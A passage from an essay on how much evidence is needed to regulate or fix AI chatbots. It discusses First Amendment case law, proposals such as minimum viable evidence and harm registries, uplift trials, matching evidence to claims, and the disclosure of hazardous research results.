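Other parts of *Brown* apply less easily to AI. The alleged harms include deaths, which makes it easier to identify an actual problem, although states would still have trouble proving what caused them. Many of the new requirements also leave people free to say and read what they like. A user can dismiss a reminder to take a break, so a court might demand less evidence for requiring one than for a ban.

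Companies object even to modest measures. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a trade group is challenging New York's law requiring mental health warnings on social media, arguing that it forces companies to deliver the state's message. A court had already blocked a similar law in Colorado.

Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that it does. JCOTS notes that users may have a right to receive the answers either way, because the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers.

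Courts have also become more willing to accept laws that protect children online. *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings considerably weaken the companies' case. One of them, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), allowed states to require age checks on pornographic websites. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio in a dispute over the state's restrictions on minors' use of social media. *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit's Ohio Social Media Ruling* (Masnick, 2026) criticizes that court for relying on horror stories and ignoring contrary evidence. It is uncertain how far *Paxton* applies to chatbots, because states could already restrict minors' access to sexual material, and most conversations with chatbots are not sexual.

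For some outputs, estimating harm depends little on the difficult question of how people behave afterwards. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on technology that turns ordinary pictures of people into sexualized ones. Such a picture can humiliate the person in it even if nobody who sees it acts on it.

*Brown* limits American governments but not developers, so it gives a developer who suspects that a chatbot encourages violence no reason to wait. The developer can change the chatbot the same day without proving anything to a judge.

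### Whether to wait for better evidence

Researchers who have studied earlier technologies disagree about how much proof to demand. Amy Orben and Nathan Matias think scientists usually work in the wrong order, according to a University of Cambridge summary of their 2025 paper in *Science*. Scientists try to prove that a product does harm before they test any remedy, and by the time they finish, the product has changed. Companies keep the data to themselves, pay for little of the research, and cite the lack of proof as a reason to do nothing.

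Orben and Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", which would let researchers start testing remedies sooner. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would decide how much evidence was enough. The panels would require less if a company obstructed independent research and concealed its own safety tests.

Lowering the standard of evidence for secretive companies makes some sense, because a company that has data on harm and refuses to share it is more likely to have found something unwelcome. Without a lower standard, any company could also avoid scrutiny by making sure that nobody could collect the evidence. Secrecy is still weak evidence of harm, since a company may be protecting its users' privacy. Such weak evidence could reasonably justify testing a break reminder, and Orben and Matias propose their lower standard for tests of this sort, not for bans.

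They also want public registries where people can report harm, similar to those for car crashes. A registry could reveal an unexpected problem within weeks. But like news reports, it could not show how often chatbots do harm.

Karen Mansfield and colleagues, in *From social media to artificial intelligence* (2025), worry more about the quality of evidence than about how quickly it arrives. They argue that research on AI and young people could repeat the errors of research on social media unless scientists correct them now. Surveys that ask teenagers only how long they spend with chatbots would reveal very little about what the chatbots tell them, no matter how many surveys were run. This is a good reason to choose measures carefully, but not necessarily to delay a safeguard, because a study's length doesn't determine whether its measures are good.

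Christopher Ferguson has long argued that overstated claims about violent games damage psychologists' credibility and distract people from more important causes of violence. *Brown* gives him some support, since every court that had considered the research had rejected it. Exaggerating the danger of chatbots today may likewise lead people to ignore a better-founded warning later. But a developer can act without exaggerating, for example by adding a safeguard while saying that the danger is only 20% likely to be real.

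Two other papers from 2025 apply the same questions to AI policy. Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, want governments to base policy on evidence and help produce that evidence, for example by requiring companies to disclose more and protecting outsiders who test models in good faith. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a high standard of proof can lead governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They recommend that governments start with rules that reveal risks.

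The two papers differ in emphasis, but both support making developers disclose more. Disclosure is usually much less burdensome than a ban, and what it reveals is useful even if the feared harm does not exist. But it will achieve little unless someone competent reads the reports. JCOTS recommends that Virginia require them, but acknowledges that the state has no oversight agency with the necessary technical expertise. JCOTS also proposes reviewing the evidence a year after a law takes effect, which would give legislators a chance to repeal what did not work.

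In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) also favours transparency, along with parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. She warns against blanket bans and moral panic. The rule above supports her preference for narrow measures, as long as they prevent a reasonable share of the harm.

People also disagree about what to do when a trial finds no effect. Many researchers rank randomized trials above all other evidence, so one null result can outweigh years of observation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that short trials can badly mislead. If long-term smokers gave up cigarettes for two weeks, they would probably gain weight and become irritable. A researcher who relied on that two-week trial might conclude that smoking is a safe way to stay slim and calm.

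Because trials of individuals miss effects that spread between friends, Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest assigning whole groups, such as online communities, to one condition or the other. They also want more trials of particular features that a company could change, instead of trials that test whether a platform is harmful overall.

Critics of short trials argue that they miss effects that build slowly or depend on what a person's friends use. This objection is much weaker for practical help from an AI model, which works at once and hardly depends on what friends use. A large uplift trial that finds no effect therefore deserves more trust than a study in which people give up chatbots for two weeks and feel no different.

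In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, suggests running large trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and relying on benchmarks for the releases in between. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a serious trial. The large trials would show whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. Righetti considers skilled staff harder to find than money, since the Active Site trial took four people more than a year.

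Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary. A good filter can take months to develop, and developers learn from early use which harmless questions it wrongly blocks. His timetable works only if developers can tighten safeguards after release, which they cannot do once they have published a model's weights. He accepts that the timetable would also fail if too much could go wrong between trials. A few months of extra risk may be tolerable if a model could help someone run online scams, but not if it could help someone start an epidemic.

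### Matching the evidence to the claim

Much of the disagreement about AI models comes from using evidence for one claim to support another. The table lists five claims that people often confuse with one another.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Commonest overstatement | What a null result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows how to do something harmful | New test questions, with the tools that users have | "It can teach anyone to do this" | The testers could not get the knowledge out of this version |
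| The model helps a person perform | A randomized trial against ordinary internet access | "There will be more attacks" | If the trial was large enough, a big benefit is unlikely for similar people and tasks |
| More people attempt harm | A randomly staggered release, or a case-control study based on chat logs | "A million users are in distress, so the chatbot is dangerous" | A large average increase is unlikely, but a few users may still be at risk |
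| More harm occurs | Crime or hospital records before and after outages and releases | "Crime fell, so the model is safe" | The net change was small, though increases and decreases may have cancelled out |
| This output caused this act | The whole conversation, with evidence about the person's earlier plans and other influences | "He used a chatbot, so it drove him to it" | This conversation probably did not matter, though others might |

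A measure needs evidence for the claim it depends on, and often for no other claim. A developer who wants to block instructions for making a pathogen has to know whether the model helps people carry them out, and should not wait until more people fall ill. A legislature that wants to ban a whole product needs to know whether it increases harm overall, compared with what people would do without it. If a family sues over a death, a court has to decide whether a conversation with the model caused that death. The average effect on all users cannot settle that question. Penicillin saves far more people than it kills, but this does not rebut evidence that it killed a particular patient.

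People also make the opposite mistake of demanding evidence for a claim that the case for a measure does not depend on. A company might refuse to fix a chatbot that tells users to hide suicidal plans from their families, because nobody has shown that chatbots raise the national suicide rate. The fix would take little effort and hardly anyone benefits from the advice, so the company has no good reason to wait for national statistics.

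### Reforms that would carry over

Several research practices that psychologists adopted after disputes like the one over games would work for AI models with some changes.

Researchers who preregister a trial of a model should specify the model's version, the tools and safeguards that came with it, and the result that would count as dangerous, as well as a hypothesis and an analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends checking whether people in the comparison group have secretly used a model. A journal may take months to review a registered report, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Reviewers could instead approve one plan that researchers reuse for each new model.

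Blinded scoring is easy to apply to AI outputs, and the assessors in the Active Site trial already worked that way. Researchers who study chat logs could mix the conversations of people who later attacked someone with those of similar people who did not, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask readers to rate how far the chatbot encouraged violence. Otherwise, a reader who knows that a murder followed is likely to find warning signs throughout the conversation.

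Forecasts take little effort to make. Without them, people could have claimed after the Active Site trial that they had expected its result. Forecasters should also write down what they would conclude from each possible outcome. A researcher who plans to dismiss a null result because the task was unrealistic would then have to say so while the organisers could still change the task.

Opponents can also design a study together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. Bushman and Ferguson, for example, could agree on the games, the measure of aggression, the number of players and the smallest effect of interest, then let someone else analyse the data, so that neither could easily blame the method afterwards. A developer and one of its critics could do the same to test whether a chatbot's memory makes delusions worse. Such projects are slow, and the partners may settle on a compromise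 that neither considers a good test, so they suit a few central disputes better than routine tests of every new model.

Publishing null results would help correct the record on games, but uplift research also needs developers to publish alarming results that they might prefer to keep quiet. Data and code should be public where possible. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers test them with new data. It also reports non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share data and code. The apparent mistake in the reanalysis of the Czech data was therefore not unusual, and outsiders could spot it only because they could examine the file. AI developers would also have to keep old versions of their models available to researchers.

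### Results too dangerous to publish

If researchers withhold information about a trial because the details could help someone make a biological weapon, readers have to trust conclusions they cannot check.

Researchers can reduce the problem when they design the trial. Active Site used a harmless virus, so it could describe its tasks more openly than if it had used a dangerous one. When a trial has to involve dangerous material, independent reviewers with full access could publicly confirm that the summary is accurate. The researchers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the report later became safe to release, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that it was the original.

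Even a bare summary could tell an attacker which model to use. Researchers could give the developer a fixed period to repair the model before they name it, as security specialists often do when they find a software flaw. Without a deadline, a developer could delay publication forever by never finishing the repair. If the weights are already public, no repair will reach every copy, and researchers may have to withhold the details permanently while warning governments and the laboratories that sell the necessary materials.

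The developer should not decide alone which results are too dangerous to publish, because a hazardous result can also embarrass the developer. An outside body could make that decision and report each year how many results it had withheld, which companies they came from, and how long they were withheld.
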